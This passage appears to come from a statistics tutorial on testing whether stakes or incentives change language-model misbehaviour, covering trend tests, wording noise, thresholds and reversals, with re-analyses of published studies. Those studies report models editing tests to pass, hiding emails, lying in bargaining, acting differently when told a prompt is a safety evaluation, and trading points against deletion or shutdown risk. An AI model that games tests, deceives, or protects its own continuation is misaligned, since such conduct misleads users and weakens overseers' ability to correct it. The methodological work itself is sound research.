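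The effect also depended on the prompt. Phi-2 lost 20.3 points on the variants with the original worked examples and 8.0 with simply reworded examples. When the prompt called for a short program instead of a written solution, it did 3.6 points better on the variants. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four alternative prompts. A change in significance doesn't by itself show that the prompt altered the effect, because a p-value can move from just below 5% to just above it when the effect has barely changed. Researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

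### How little a staircase proves

Some claims of a dose-response rest only on a chart whose bars rise from left to right. If noise alone determines the order of L stakes levels, every order is equally likely, and the chance of the predicted one is

> 1 / L!

If the stakes have no effect and the levels differ only by random wording noise, the probability that the results rise steadily with the stakes is 1 in 6 for three levels, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. An experimenter who would also have reported a steady fall has to double these probabilities.

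Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will show a steady trend by chance. With six independent models and three stakes levels, the probability that at least one model's results rise in the predicted order is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 67%. If a steady fall also counts, the probability is 91%.

If the models were independent, a rise at each step across the three stakes levels in all six models would be strong evidence of a trend, since chance would produce that result once in 46,656 experiments. But models that receive the same three prompts may all react to the same loaded phrase, in which case six results provide little more evidence than one.

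A real effect can also fail to produce rates that rise at every level. If the true rates are 14%, 20% and 26%, sampling noise will put at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order in about 13% of experiments with 200 runs per level. A test that uses the sizes of the differences, or combines the orders from several wordings, is better than a chart both for detecting real trends and for avoiding false ones.

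### Which test to use

The *Cochran–Armitage test* is the standard trend test for yes-or-no outcomes. Let x_j be the score for stakes level j, k_j the number of runs with misbehaviour out of n_j, and p the overall rate. Then

> z = Σ x_j (k_j − n_j·p) / √( p(1 − p) Σ n_j (x_j − x̄)² )

In the invented experiment, the three levels had 28, 40 and 52 cases of misbehaviour, and an even split would have put 40 in each. With scores of −1, 0 and 1, the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and the denominator is 8, so z is 3. This is the pooled test with the 51% false-alarm rate, and it is appropriate only when the runs are independent, for example when a company cares about a single fixed template and varies only the amount in it.

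The *Jonckheere–Terpstra test* suits experiments in which the levels cannot share wordings, such as those that use "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic". Each wording contributes one number, its misbehaviour rate. The experimenter takes every pair of wordings from different levels and counts the pairs in which the wording with higher stakes has the higher rate. This count is the test statistic, J.

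Suppose three low-stakes wordings have rates of 6%, 12% and 20%, three medium-stakes wordings 14%, 18% and 30%, and three high-stakes wordings 16%, 28% and 36%. The averages rise from 13% to 21% to 27%. J, the number of pairs of wordings from different levels in which the higher-stakes wording has the higher rate, is 21 out of a possible 27. If stakes had no effect, J would average 13.5, and the chance of a J of at least 21 (the one-sided p-value) would be 0.061. With only one wording per level, the p-value could never be lower than 1/6.

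Four other tests are for experiments that run every wording at every level.

*Page's test* ranks the levels within each wording, from 1 for the lowest rate to L for the highest. It then multiplies each level's total rank by the level's position and adds up the results:

> L_Page = 1·R_1 + 2·R_2 + 3·R_3 + ...

where R_j is the sum of the ranks at level j. The comparison takes place within each wording, so a wording that raises the rate equally at every level has no effect on the result. The test needs only the order of the levels, not the distances between them.

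A *permutation test* within wordings assumes that, if stakes don't matter, the rates for each wording could equally well have come in any order. A program shuffles the stakes labels separately for each wording and recalculates the average slope, either for every possible arrangement or for a large random sample of them. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a slope at least as extreme as the observed one. Shuffling whole cells (all the runs for one wording at one stakes level) is safer than shuffling individual runs, because shuffling runs treats anything odd about one wording at one level as an effect of stakes.

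A *t-test on the slopes* reduces each wording to its slope and divides the average slope by its standard error. It assumes that the slopes are roughly normally distributed or that there are many of them.

A *logistic mixed model* uses all the runs at once, and is the most flexible option for unbalanced designs or several scenarios. For wording k in scenario d,

> log-odds of misbehaviour = a + a_k + a_d + (b + b_k + b_d)·x

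The terms a_k and a_d let the starting rate differ between wordings and scenarios (random intercepts), and b_k and b_d let the effect of stakes differ (random slopes). In the notation of common statistical software, this is

> misbehaviour ~ stakes + (1 + stakes | wording) + (1 + stakes | scenario)

with a unique label for each wording.

It is easy to leave out the random slopes by mistake, because the model still runs and appears to account for wording. Lin's sample code includes only random intercepts, but Lin advises adding random slopes when the manipulation varies within groups, as stakes do here, unless the software can't fit them. Suppose slopes vary between wordings by 10 points and an experiment spreads 600 runs over five wordings. With random intercepts alone, the estimated standard error would be about 2.0 points instead of the true 4.9, and the analysis would detect a trend 42%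 of the time when none exists.

### A worked example

This invented experiment has six wordings at three stakes levels, with 50 runs in each cell. The averages match those of the original example.

| Wording | Low | Medium | High | Ranks | Slope (points per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 14% | 22% | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| B | 20% | 30% | 44% | 1, 2, 3 | 12 |
| C | 16% | 26% | 24% | 1, 3, 2 | 4 |
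| D | 4% | 6% | 18% | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| E | 26% | 28% | 24% | 2, 3, 1 | −1 |
| F | 10% | 16% | 24% | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Average | 14% | 20% | 26% | | 6 |

For Page's test, the ranks add up to 7 at low stakes, 14 at medium and 15 at high, so

> L_Page = 1×7 + 2×14 + 3×15 = 80

The statistic has a maximum of 84 and would average 72 if the levels came in random order. Of the 46,656 possible sets of ranks, 611 give 80 or more, so a result of 80 has a one-sided p-value of 0.013.

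For the t-test, the six slopes average 6 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The standard error is 4.3/√6 = 1.75, so t is 3.4. With six slopes, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the average, from 1.5 to 10.5 points.

The table compares two-sided p-values, which count equally extreme falls as well as rises. The last test reverses the sign of each slope at random, so it does not require the slopes to be normally distributed.

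| Test | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cochran–Armitage on the pooled runs | 0.0002 |
| Permutation of levels within wordings | 0.001 |
| t-test on the slopes | 0.019 |
| Page's test | 0.026 |
| Random reversal of the slopes' signs | 0.063 |

The pooled test's standard error is 1.6 points, close to the t-test's 1.75, because every wording appears at every level. Its p-value is much smaller mainly because it treats the error as known, while the t-test accounts for the uncertainty of estimating it from six numbers. Page's test ignores the size of each change, so wording E's small dip at high stakes counts against the trend as much as a large drop would, and wording B's 24-point rise counts no more than wording A's 14-point rise.

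A significant result from any of these tests supports an overall trend, but it does not show that the rate rises at every step. Showing that requires the tests for reversals in the next section.

### Conclusions about these wordings and about wordings in general

The tests also have different null hypotheses. For the permutation test and Page's test, the null hypothesis is that stakes make no difference under any of the wordings tested. For the t-test and the mixed model with random slopes, it is that the average slope is zero across all the wordings the experimenter might have written.

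Suppose an experiment had enough runs to measure the slopes for six wordings almost perfectly, as 15, 1, −1, 1, −2 and 4 points. Stakes certainly affect this model's behaviour under at least some of these wordings, and the six slopes average 3 points. But another six wordings might not include one with a slope of 15. A t-test on the six slopes gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a p-value of 0.29, so the experiment does not establish a positive average for wordings in general.

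Using Page's test for the general claim can therefore produce false positives. In an extreme case, every wording has a strong slope that is equally likely to be upward or downward. The average slope over all possible wordings is then zero, but with many wordings a one-sided Page's test would indicate a rising trend about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

The narrower conclusion is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether any of six prompts in use makes a model sensitive to stakes.

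### Experiments with few wordings

An experimenter can show that stakes matter under the wordings tested even with few wordings. If results rise in the predicted order across three stakes levels under each of two wordings, Page's test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/36. Generalizing to other wordings requires testing more of them. A 95% interval from a t-test extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average with three wordings, 2.8 with five and 2.1 with 20. A sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the signs of the wordings' estimated trends, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 5% with fewer than six wordings.

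Mixed models can also be unreliable with only a handful of wordings, because they have to estimate the variation between wordings from those few examples. Lin suggests about 20 or more clusters (groups of related runs, such as all those with one wording) for stable estimates. Below that number, ordinary cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for related runs, can be too small and need a correction. With fewer than five clusters, Lin recommends treating the results as essentially descriptive. When every wording has the same number of runs, averaging the runs within each wording before the analysis is a sound alternative to a more complex model.

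Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, give an example with 20 clusters. They tested whether models respond differently to a request when the prompt describes it as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. They used two paraphrases of each of the 20 requests and ran each paraphrase seven times under each description, for 840 runs per model.

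The main test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, used 20 numbers instead of 840. Each number was the difference in the model's behaviour between two descriptions for a single request. The test ranks these differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, refused 59.3% of the time when the prompt mentioned an evaluation and 47.5% of the time with the neutral description (p = 0.007). A logistic regression with cluster-robust standard errors led to the same conclusion.

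They also preregistered a comparison with wording noise, predicting that changing the description would shift behaviour more, or more consistently, than changing the paraphrase. The comparison uses the absolute size of each request's paraphrase effect because the labels "paraphrase A" and "paraphrase B" are arbitrary. If A raises refusals for half the requests and lowers them by the same amount for the rest, its average effect is zero even when wording has a large effect on each request. They postponed this test in the pilot, so the pilot results do not yet show that the description has a larger effect than the paraphrase.

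The protocol also used only one wording for each description, although it varied the wording of the requests. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the phrase "internal safety evaluation" may have made the model more cautious because it mentions safety, and they plan to test other phrases. A stakes experiment should vary the wording of the incentive as much as the wording of the task.

### Rates near zero or one

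When misbehaviour is rare, a few cases can decide the result. With 600 runs split evenly across three stakes levels, a model might cheat in only four, all at the highest level. Under a pooled test, the chance of all four falling there is about 1 in 81 if stakes have no effect. But if all four came from one wording, the evidence for a general trend comes from that wording alone.

Burnat and Davidson encountered this problem with harmful compliance, in which a model provides the harmful information requested. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct complied in 48 runs, 29 of them on a single request. Compliance was 3.6 points lower under the evaluation description than under the live-user one. This difference had a p-value of 0.024 on the Wilcoxon test but 0.175 in the logistic regression. Fourteen of the 20 requests showed no difference, so the Wilcoxon result depends on the other six.

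They also tested whether the effect of the evaluation description on harmful compliance changed during the model's later training. The regression gave a p-value of 0.025, and a bootstrap over requests gave 0.18. They kept the first as their main figure because some resamples contained almost no harmful compliance, which made the bootstrap's error estimates unstable. That is a reasonable explanation, but the instability also shows that the result depends on very few requests.

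Rates of exactly 0% or 100% also cause problems. If a model never cheats at low stakes but sometimes does at high stakes, an ordinary logistic regression's estimate of the stakes effect may go towards infinity. A Bayesian model or a penalised regression can prevent this by discouraging extreme estimates. Page's test loses power when several cells tie at zero. If nearly every cell is at 0% or 100%, adjusting the scenario in a pilot is better than looking for a more sophisticated test.

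### Choosing the scale for stakes

Any test based on a slope needs a number for each stakes level. Coding $100, $10,000 and $1,000,000 as −1, 0 and 1 puts them on a logarithmic scale, where each hundredfold increase counts the same. On a linear dollar scale, the first two levels are almost identical, so the test mostly compares the million-dollar prompt with the other two.

The scale used for the stakes levels can determine whether a trend is statistically significant. If the rates were 14%, 26% and 26% with 200 runs per level, the Cochran–Armitage test would give a p-value of 0.004 on a logarithmic scale and 0.09 on a linear one. A logarithmic scale suits a model that responds to proportional changes, but it can't include an incentive of zero, which is another reason to analyse that condition separately. Page's test needs no scale because it uses only the order of the levels. Tukey's trend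 test uses linear, logarithmic and rank scales together and corrects for the multiple comparisons. Testing each scale separately and reporting only the best result makes a false positive more likely.

### Testing several models

With several models, the Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. For m models, the smallest p-value has to be below 5%/m, the next smallest below 5%/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. With six models, the first threshold is 0.8%. In the GSM-Symbolic re-analysis, which had 20 models, the first threshold was 0.25%, and the second-smallest p-value was 1.3%, too high to pass.

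With a correction of this kind, the experimenter can tell which models respond to stakes. To test whether the models respond on average, the experimenter can average the slopes across models for each wording and run a t-test on those averages. This allows for the possibility that one odd wording affected every model. The conclusion then applies to wordings in general, but only to the models tested. Generalising to other models would mean treating the models as a sample too, and six related models are a poor sample.

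A claim that one model responds more strongly than another needs its own test, because a significant slope for one model and not for the other doesn't establish it. Since both models saw the same wordings, the experimenter can subtract one model's slope from the other's for each wording and test the differences.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can defend many ways of analysing one experiment, and anyone who tries several is likely to find a trend somewhere. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before the data exist, removes most of this freedom. The plan for a stakes experiment should state the predicted direction, the main measure of misbehaviour, the wordings, the scale for stakes, the number of runs, and the test that will decide the result. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the plan predicts a direction and treats a trend in the opposite direction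 as no support for the prediction.

Lin recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons, correcting for their number, and labelling everything else exploratory. Developing prompts takes trial and error, so Lin suggests first registering a plan for developing and checking them, then registering the final experiment. The report should disclose any abandoned prompts, because a trend that appears on the seventh attempt is weaker evidence than the same trend on the first.

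## Telling thresholds and reversals from brittle responses

A trend test can miss a large response to stakes. A model that always cheats at medium stakes but never at low or high ones has a slope of zero. So does a model that switches from never cheating to always cheating at $5,000, if the experiment stops at $1,000. A significant slope is ambiguous too, because a steady rise, a sudden switch and a mixture of conflicting responses can all produce one. Before seeing any data, experimenters need to work out from the payoffs which shape to expect, and then examine the shape of the actual response.

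### Deriving the expected shape from the payoffs

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, derived a threshold and then tested it. The behaviour was helpful instead of harmful, but the method is the same. An agent could answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a cost k to uncover a hazard that threatened its partner. Uncovering the hazard made the team succeed, and the agent received a share α of the team's reward, which was worth 1 in total. With the partner's behaviour fixed, the gain from helping was

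> α − 0.35 − k

A model that maximises its own payoff should therefore never help when α is below 0.35 + k and always help when it is above. GPT-5.6 Sol came very close to this, helping in 0% of decisions just below the threshold, 68.9% at the threshold and 100% just above it. Across nine values of k, the share at which it switched differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. An experiment that tested only shares well below the threshold would probably have found no response.

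Other models show why the whole range matters. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point, helping in 14.8% of decisions just below it and 100% at it. But it helped in 46.3% of all the decisions where helping lowered its payoff, so it must have helped more often far below the threshold than just below it. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of those decisions. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so a failure to understand the incentive doesn't explain its nearly flat response. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and gave priority to the partner's safety.

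The predicted threshold also depends on which alternatives the experimenter assumes the model compares. In another version of the game, both agents chose freely. Helping is the better choice up to a cost of 0.30 if an agent compares both of them helping with neither helping, but only up to 0.15 if it compares helping with not helping while its partner keeps helping. Sol helped 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40, which fits the first comparison. An experimenter who chose between the two predictions after seeing these figures would have a much weaker case than one who chose beforehand.

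Payoffs can also predict a reversal, if higher stakes bring higher costs. Suppose a coding agent earns R points when its tests pass, and honest work succeeds half the time. Editing the test file always works but costs 30 points. Larger projects get closer review, so a reviewer catches the edit with probability R/1000, in which case the agent loses the reward and pays a fine of 100. The gain from cheating is then

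> 0.4R − R²/1000 − 30

The gain is positive only when R is between 100 and 300, so with rewards of 50, 200 and 400 points, a payoff-maximiser would cheat 0%, 100% and 0% of the time. Fixing the chance of review at 10% in the prompt would test this explanation. The gain would then be 0.4R − 40, so the model should start cheating above 100 points and continue at all higher rewards.

Many verbal incentives come without stated payoffs, so the experimenter can't derive a threshold and can predict only the direction of the effect. The experimenter should then treat any threshold or reversal in the results as a hypothesis to test in a second experiment.

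### Five response patterns

The same average curve can come from very different individual curves, so the patterns are defined by what happens under each wording.

| Pattern | Under each wording | Average over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | The rate rises (or falls) over several levels, by similar amounts for each wording | Similar to the individual curves |
| Threshold | The rate is steady, jumps, and is steady again | A jump if all wordings switch at the same level, otherwise a gradual rise |
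| Flat or saturated | The rate hardly changes; in a saturated response it stays near 0% or 100% | Flat |
| Reversal | The rate rises and then falls (or the opposite), turning at about the same level | A peak or dip, often lower and wider than the individual ones |
| Brittle | The rate changes with stakes under some wordings but is flat or moves the other way under others | Almost any shape, including a steady rise |

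If the model switches in the same direction under every wording, it is responding to the stakes, and the wording affects only the threshold at which it switches. The response is brittle if rewording the prompt makes the switch disappear or change direction.

A sharp threshold doesn't prove that a model is weighing payoffs sensibly. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided whether a user should accept money for enduring an inconvenience, such as a painful electric shock. Most had sharp boundaries between accepting and refusing. But Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly 67% of the maximum intensity. A model that weighed pain against money should have required more for a 60% shock than for a 10% one. Varying both the payment and the inconvenience, as this experiment did, can expose a rule that would look like a sensible trade-off if only one of them changed.

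### How averaging can turn switches into a slope

In this invented example, five wordings each produce a complete switch, but at different stakes levels.

| Wording | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
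| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The average misbehavior rate rises by 20 points per level, but the model doesn't respond gradually under any wording. At level 5 the average is 60%, although the rate under each wording is either 0% or 100%. Under wording C, raising the stakes from level 3 to level 4 has no effect, and raising them from level 4 to level 5 moves the rate from 0% to 100%.

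Plotting a separate curve for each wording shows the level at which the response switches under that wording. The experimenter can then report these switching points. Here they average 5, and their standard deviation of 1.6 levels is the wording noise in the threshold.

Averaging can also hide responses in opposite directions. *Artificial Effort* acknowledges that its near-zero average effect of money could conceal some models that improved and others that got worse. Han and colleagues found substantial cancellation of this kind when they rescaled the penalties in their prisoner's dilemma. Averaged over five models, the cooperation rate varied by 15 percentage points across the scales, but for three of the models it varied by 19, 24 and 64 points.

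Measuring the curve for a single wording takes more runs per cell than estimating an average slope. With 10 runs and a true rate of 50%, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, enough to make a steady rise look like a threshold or a reversal. With 50 runs it is 7 points. A sensible plan is to estimate the average slope from many wordings with few runs each, then run a handful of those wordings many more times to find the shape of their curves.

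### Testing an apparent reversal

Suppose the rates for one wording at four incentive levels are 14%, 30%, 22% and 34%, with 100 runs at each. The fall from 30% to 22% could be a real reversal or sampling noise. *Isotonic regression* finds the closest set of rates that never falls by averaging neighbouring rates that are in the wrong order. Here it gives 14%, 26%, 26% and 34%.

The experimenter then compares this fit with an unconstrained one, which simply uses the observed rate at each level. If r is the observed rate, f the isotonic rate and n the number of runs at a level, the difference in fit is

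> 2 Σ n·[ r·ln(r/f) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − f)) ]

Here the difference is 1.7. A program can estimate how unusual that is by simulating many experiments in which the isotonic rates are the true ones. A difference this large would occur in about one in ten of them, so the data give little reason to believe in a reversal. With several wordings, the program can fit each one separately and add up the differences. This tests for a reversal under the wordings in the experiment, but a claim about wordings in general still requires treating each wording as one observation, as in the trend tests.

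Many researchers instead add a squared term to a regression and infer a reversal if the term is significant. But the term can also be significant when the curve only flattens. Suppose the true rates at five levels are 10%, 40%, 50%, 52% and 53%. These rates never fall, but the best-fitting quadratic curve goes through 12%, 36%, 50%, 56% and 51%, which drops at the end.

*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) explains that a quadratic curve can't rise steeply and then stay level, so fitting a steep section in one place may force it to turn down somewhere else. His example is a study which concluded that moderate use of AI made workers most creative. About 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use and fewer than 10% were near the top. When he removed the workers with the lowest AI use, the apparent decline in creativity at high AI use disappeared. A well-known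 2005 finding that innovation rises and then falls with competition may have the same problem. *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) argues that the plotted data look more like a curve that levels off.

Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test for a rise followed by a fall, which requires the fitted curve to have a significantly positive slope at the lowest level and a significantly negative one at the highest. This rules out curves that bend without turning or turn only outside the tested range. But the slopes still come from the fitted curve, and Simonsohn objects that the test is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. The five rates above support his objection. With 200 runs per level, the fitted slope at the top is −9 points per level, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.01, so the test would wrongly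 report a fall.

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) instead splits the levels into a low group and a high group and fits a straight line to each. The lines don't have to meet. The test finds a reversal only if the two slopes have opposite signs and are both significant. In the five-level example, the line through the top three levels rises by 1.5 points per level, so the test finds no reversal. In the creativity study, the test gave a p-value of 0.81. The result depends on the split point, which Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure chooses to strengthen the weaker line, even though this weakens the stronger one.

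The test could originally find false reversals about 20% of the time when one part of the data was noisier than another. Simonsohn corrected this with robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise everywhere. This correction matters for misbehaviour rates because a rate near 50% varies more between batches of runs than one near zero. The standard errors also have to allow for runs that share a wording.

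Three stakes levels are too few to fit two lines, and a quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three rates, so its fit can't be tested. The experimenter can still test for a peak by calculating two differences for each wording, medium minus low and medium minus high, and checking that both averages across wordings are significantly above zero. But three levels can't reliably distinguish a gradual rise from a threshold, because either could produce rates of 0%, 50% and 100%. If the payoffs predict a threshold, it is better to place levels close to it on both sides, as Malenfant did.

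### Showing that a response is flat

A slope that isn't significant may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. An *equivalence test* distinguishes these cases. The experimenter decides in advance on the smallest slope that would matter, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a larger rise and one to rule out a larger fall.

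Zhou and Ackerman, who tested whether models write better for outcomes they prefer, report enough detail to try this. The win rate of texts written for the preferred outcome rose by 0.7 percentage points per unit of preference strength, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The 90% interval would run from about −1.4 to 2.8. This rules out an effect of 5 points per unit but not one of 2, so whether the response counts as flat depends on how large an effect must be to matter.

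Showing that stakes have no effect often takes more data than showing that they have one. The experiment with 600 runs and 20 wordings in the section on the noise floor had a standard error of 2.1 points, so even an estimated slope of exactly zero would rule out only slopes steeper than about 3.6 points per step.

A flat slope also doesn't rule out a reversal, as the agent with rates of 0%, 100% and 0% shows. Researchers can also run equivalence tests on the differences between levels, or test for a response of any shape by measuring the gap between the highest and lowest rates. That gap is almost never zero, even if stakes have no effect, so it has to be compared with a baseline. To get one, Han and colleagues shuffled the labels for the payoff scales 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cooperation dipped at some of the small scales and then recovered,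 only about 0.25% of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. Incentives alone should produce a flat line here, so the dip is hard to explain as a response to them.

When a response is saturated, for example because the model never cheats at any level of the stakes, the test may show very precisely that the rate doesn't change. The stakes could still be affecting how close the model comes to cheating. A scenario with a higher starting rate, or a positive control, would help show whether they are.

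### Thresholds of stated pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) contains early examples of several of these patterns, from models that are now long out of date. Models played a game in which the goal was to maximise points. They chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". Keeling and colleagues described the pain either with a number from 1 to 10 or with one of eight phrases from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each prompt 50 times. A second experiment offered pleasure for choosing 2.

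Four of the nine models switched from mostly maximising points to mostly avoiding pain or seeking pleasure in at least one version. Others made nearly the same choice at every intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, avoided even the mildest pain and almost always chose points over pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's switch on the verbal pain scale was one of the clearest thresholds in the study, so clean that the logistic regression could not estimate it. An analyst who relied on that regression would have overlooked the switch, which is missing from the plot of significant trends.

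Comparing the numerical and verbal scales tests the effect of wording, although their levels don't correspond exactly. GPT-4o switched to avoiding pain on the numerical scale but not on the verbal one, which makes that response brittle. Command R+ switched on both, but on the verbal scale it went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly, refusing to play in more than three-quarters of runs at "extremely intense" but in fewer than a tenth at "excruciating".

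The game's payoffs don't explain why a model would accept the worst pain, labelled "excruciating", after avoiding lesser pain. Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models failed to register the word's intended severity. On the pleasure scale, Command R+ also chose pleasure more often when it was "extremely mild" than when it was "mild", as though "extremely" had more influence than "mild". These apparent reversals are therefore probably brittle responses to particular words. Replacing "excruciating" with "agonising" or "unbearable" would test this.

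Keeling and colleagues caution against concluding from inconsistent trade-offs that a model lacks any detailed representation of pain. They expect switching points to move with the prompt, and suggest that safety training may override a graded response in some versions. That is possible, but it concerns what is inside the model. A switch that appears on one scale but not the other supports a claim about behaviour on the first scale only.

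### Classifying 48 responses to threats and rewards

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used the same game but replaced pain and pleasure with consequences specific to AI, such as deletion, shutdown, human oversight or free time. They tested eight models in six scenarios, with 11 levels of intensity and 50 runs at each level. Intensity had a significant effect on the model's choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. They judged only five combinations to show coherent trade-offs, one gradual and four with thresholds. Another 17 showed weak trade-offs and 26 showed none.

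The gap between 23 and five shows that a significant slope establishes little about a response's shape, but the classification is probably too strict about gradual responses. A response counted as coherent only if the observed rate never moved in the wrong direction between neighbouring levels. Suppose the true rate rises steadily from 10% to 90% over 11 levels. With 50 runs per level, sampling noise would cause at least one apparent fall in more than four out of five experiments. A switch from exactly 0% to exactly 100% has no sampling noise and passes easily, which may partly explain why four of the five coherent responses were thresholds.

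In nine of the 17 "weak" combinations, the rate varied by at least 80 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 0% to 100% as the risk of deletion varied, but the combination counted as weak because the curve was too irregular. Comparing isotonic and unconstrained fits would show which irregularities were too large to be sampling noise alone.

The classification can also be too broad. It counted Claude Opus 4.1's response to deletion as a coherent threshold, with an estimated switching point of 0.5. Because the levels were whole numbers, a switching point of 0.5 means the model chose the most points only when there was no risk of deletion. This shows that the model responded to the presence of a risk, but not that the size of the risk mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5's threshold is more informative because the model accepted risks up to level 4 and refused them from level 5, which the scale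 implies is a 50% chance. But the game assigned no point value to avoiding deletion, so its rules don't predict any particular threshold.

Mikaelson and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a sentence announcing that this was the final round. GPT-4o's switching point for oversight fell from 7.3 to 3.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses barely changed. For GPT-5, the effect of capability restrictions was no longer significant (the p-value rose from 0.00002 to 0.15), and they interpret this as a sign that the model had been protecting its ability to score in later rounds. But the slope only changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and the repeat had 10 runs per level instead of 50. With a fifth of the data, an unchanged slope would have had a p-value of about 0.06, so the smaller sample explains most of the rise in the p-value.

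Each scenario had a single template, so the experiment can't separate thresholds that hold across wordings from those that don't. Agreement with related studies wouldn't help much, because they describe the game in almost the same words. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reuses the pain and pleasure prompts from Keeling and colleagues, and *Beyond Mimicry* copies most of the text of those prompts.

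### A spike in a single cell

Inbox Triage, an email-sorting task by Zaman and colleagues, contains a possible reversal that a trend test would miss. An agent sorted 20 messages for a product manager, under pressure to hide those on a certain topic. The score was the rate at which it mishandled messages on that topic minus the rate for other messages. GPT-5.5's score rose noticeably in only one of 15 combinations of framing and incentive, the "selfish" framing with the moderate incentive. The score was close to zero at the lowest and highest incentives, and the overall incentive slope was 0.000.

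The average score for the selfish framing was 0.057 across the three incentive levels. If the other two cells were near zero, the spike was about 0.17. It comes from 12 runs, covering three difficulty levels, two topics and two repeats. Some inboxes had only two messages on the sensitive topic, so mishandling one of them could raise a run's score by 0.5. Four such errors could account for the whole spike. The experiment also had 90 such cells across six models, so there were many opportunities for one to stand out by chance.

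The spike could also come from the wording. The selfish framing begins "Help keep Alex focused", and the moderate incentive is a promised evaluation of "how well you keep Alex focused on core work". The high incentive refers to the fraction of Alex's attention spent on core work and doesn't use the words "keep Alex focused". Only the cell with the spike contains that phrase twice, and the repetition may have made it sound more like an instruction.

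The reversal could also be real. The high incentive's warning that such messages count against the agent's metric might make the request look improper and lead the model to refuse. Zaman and colleagues suggest something similar about framing, describing GPT-5.5 as a model that follows a light hint but declines explicit permission to hide messages. That description depends heavily on the same 12 runs, since the spike is what raises the average for the selfish framing.

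An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by writing 20 new versions of the framing and the three incentives. Half would repeat a phrase from the framing in the moderate incentive, and half would avoid any repetition. Running every version 12 times at each level would give 240 runs per level. The plan should predict that the moderate incentive will produce more hiding than either of the others, and the analysis should exclude the original 12 runs, because they are the reason for suspecting a reversal. If hiding peaks at the moderate incentive only in versions with the repeated phrase, the response is brittle. If it peaks there in both halves, the experimenter could then add the sentence about the topic counting against the metric to the moderate incentive and see whether the hiding stops.

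## What published incentive experiments show once wording is allowed for

The clearest published evidence that incentives affect misbehaviour comes from a bargaining game in which only the size of a penalty changed between prompts. Promised rewards have mostly not improved models' work, and two reported effects of changing the incentive have simpler explanations. Only one of these studies reworded the incentive itself, so nobody knows how much most of these results depend on its exact wording.

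### A penalty for lying

Zaman and colleagues ran 13,590 scenarios with six models, six tasks and three incentive levels. In one task, Debate, a model argued the false side of a factual question before three model jurors. In another, Committee, a model rated four candidates while secretly affiliated with one of them. The experiment also varied the framing (the instructions about honesty) and the difficulty, which determined how much manipulation would help the model succeed.

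The table shows the absolute value of each slope, averaged over the six models. The last column is the incentive slope divided by the larger of the other two.

| Task | Incentive slope | Largest other slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.250 | 0.112 (framing) | 2.2 |
| Committee | 0.181 | 0.603 (difficulty) | 0.3 |
| Inbox Triage | 0.079 | 0.104 (framing) | 0.8 |
| Village Commons | 0.054 | 0.168 (framing) | 0.3 |
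| Debate | 0.014 | 0.056 (difficulty) | 0.3 |
| Sales | 0.010 | 0.087 (difficulty) | 0.1 |

In Bargaining, the penalty mattered more than the framing or the difficulty. Five of the six models lied less as the penalty rose, with slopes from about −0.16 to −0.40. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without built-in reasoning, had a slope of just −0.022.

Claude Opus 4.7 lied in 11.9% of cases overall, but that average conceals a sharp change. Its slope was −0.159. If that slope is the change in the lying rate per penalty level, the rate fell by about 32 percentage points between the lowest level and the highest. An average of 11.9% is then possible only if Claude lied in about a third of cases with no penalty and in at most 4% with a penalty of 80. That looks like a threshold somewhere between 0 and 80. Claude could have been responding to the size of the penalty or just to its existence, and testing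 penalties of 10, 20 and 40 would help show which.

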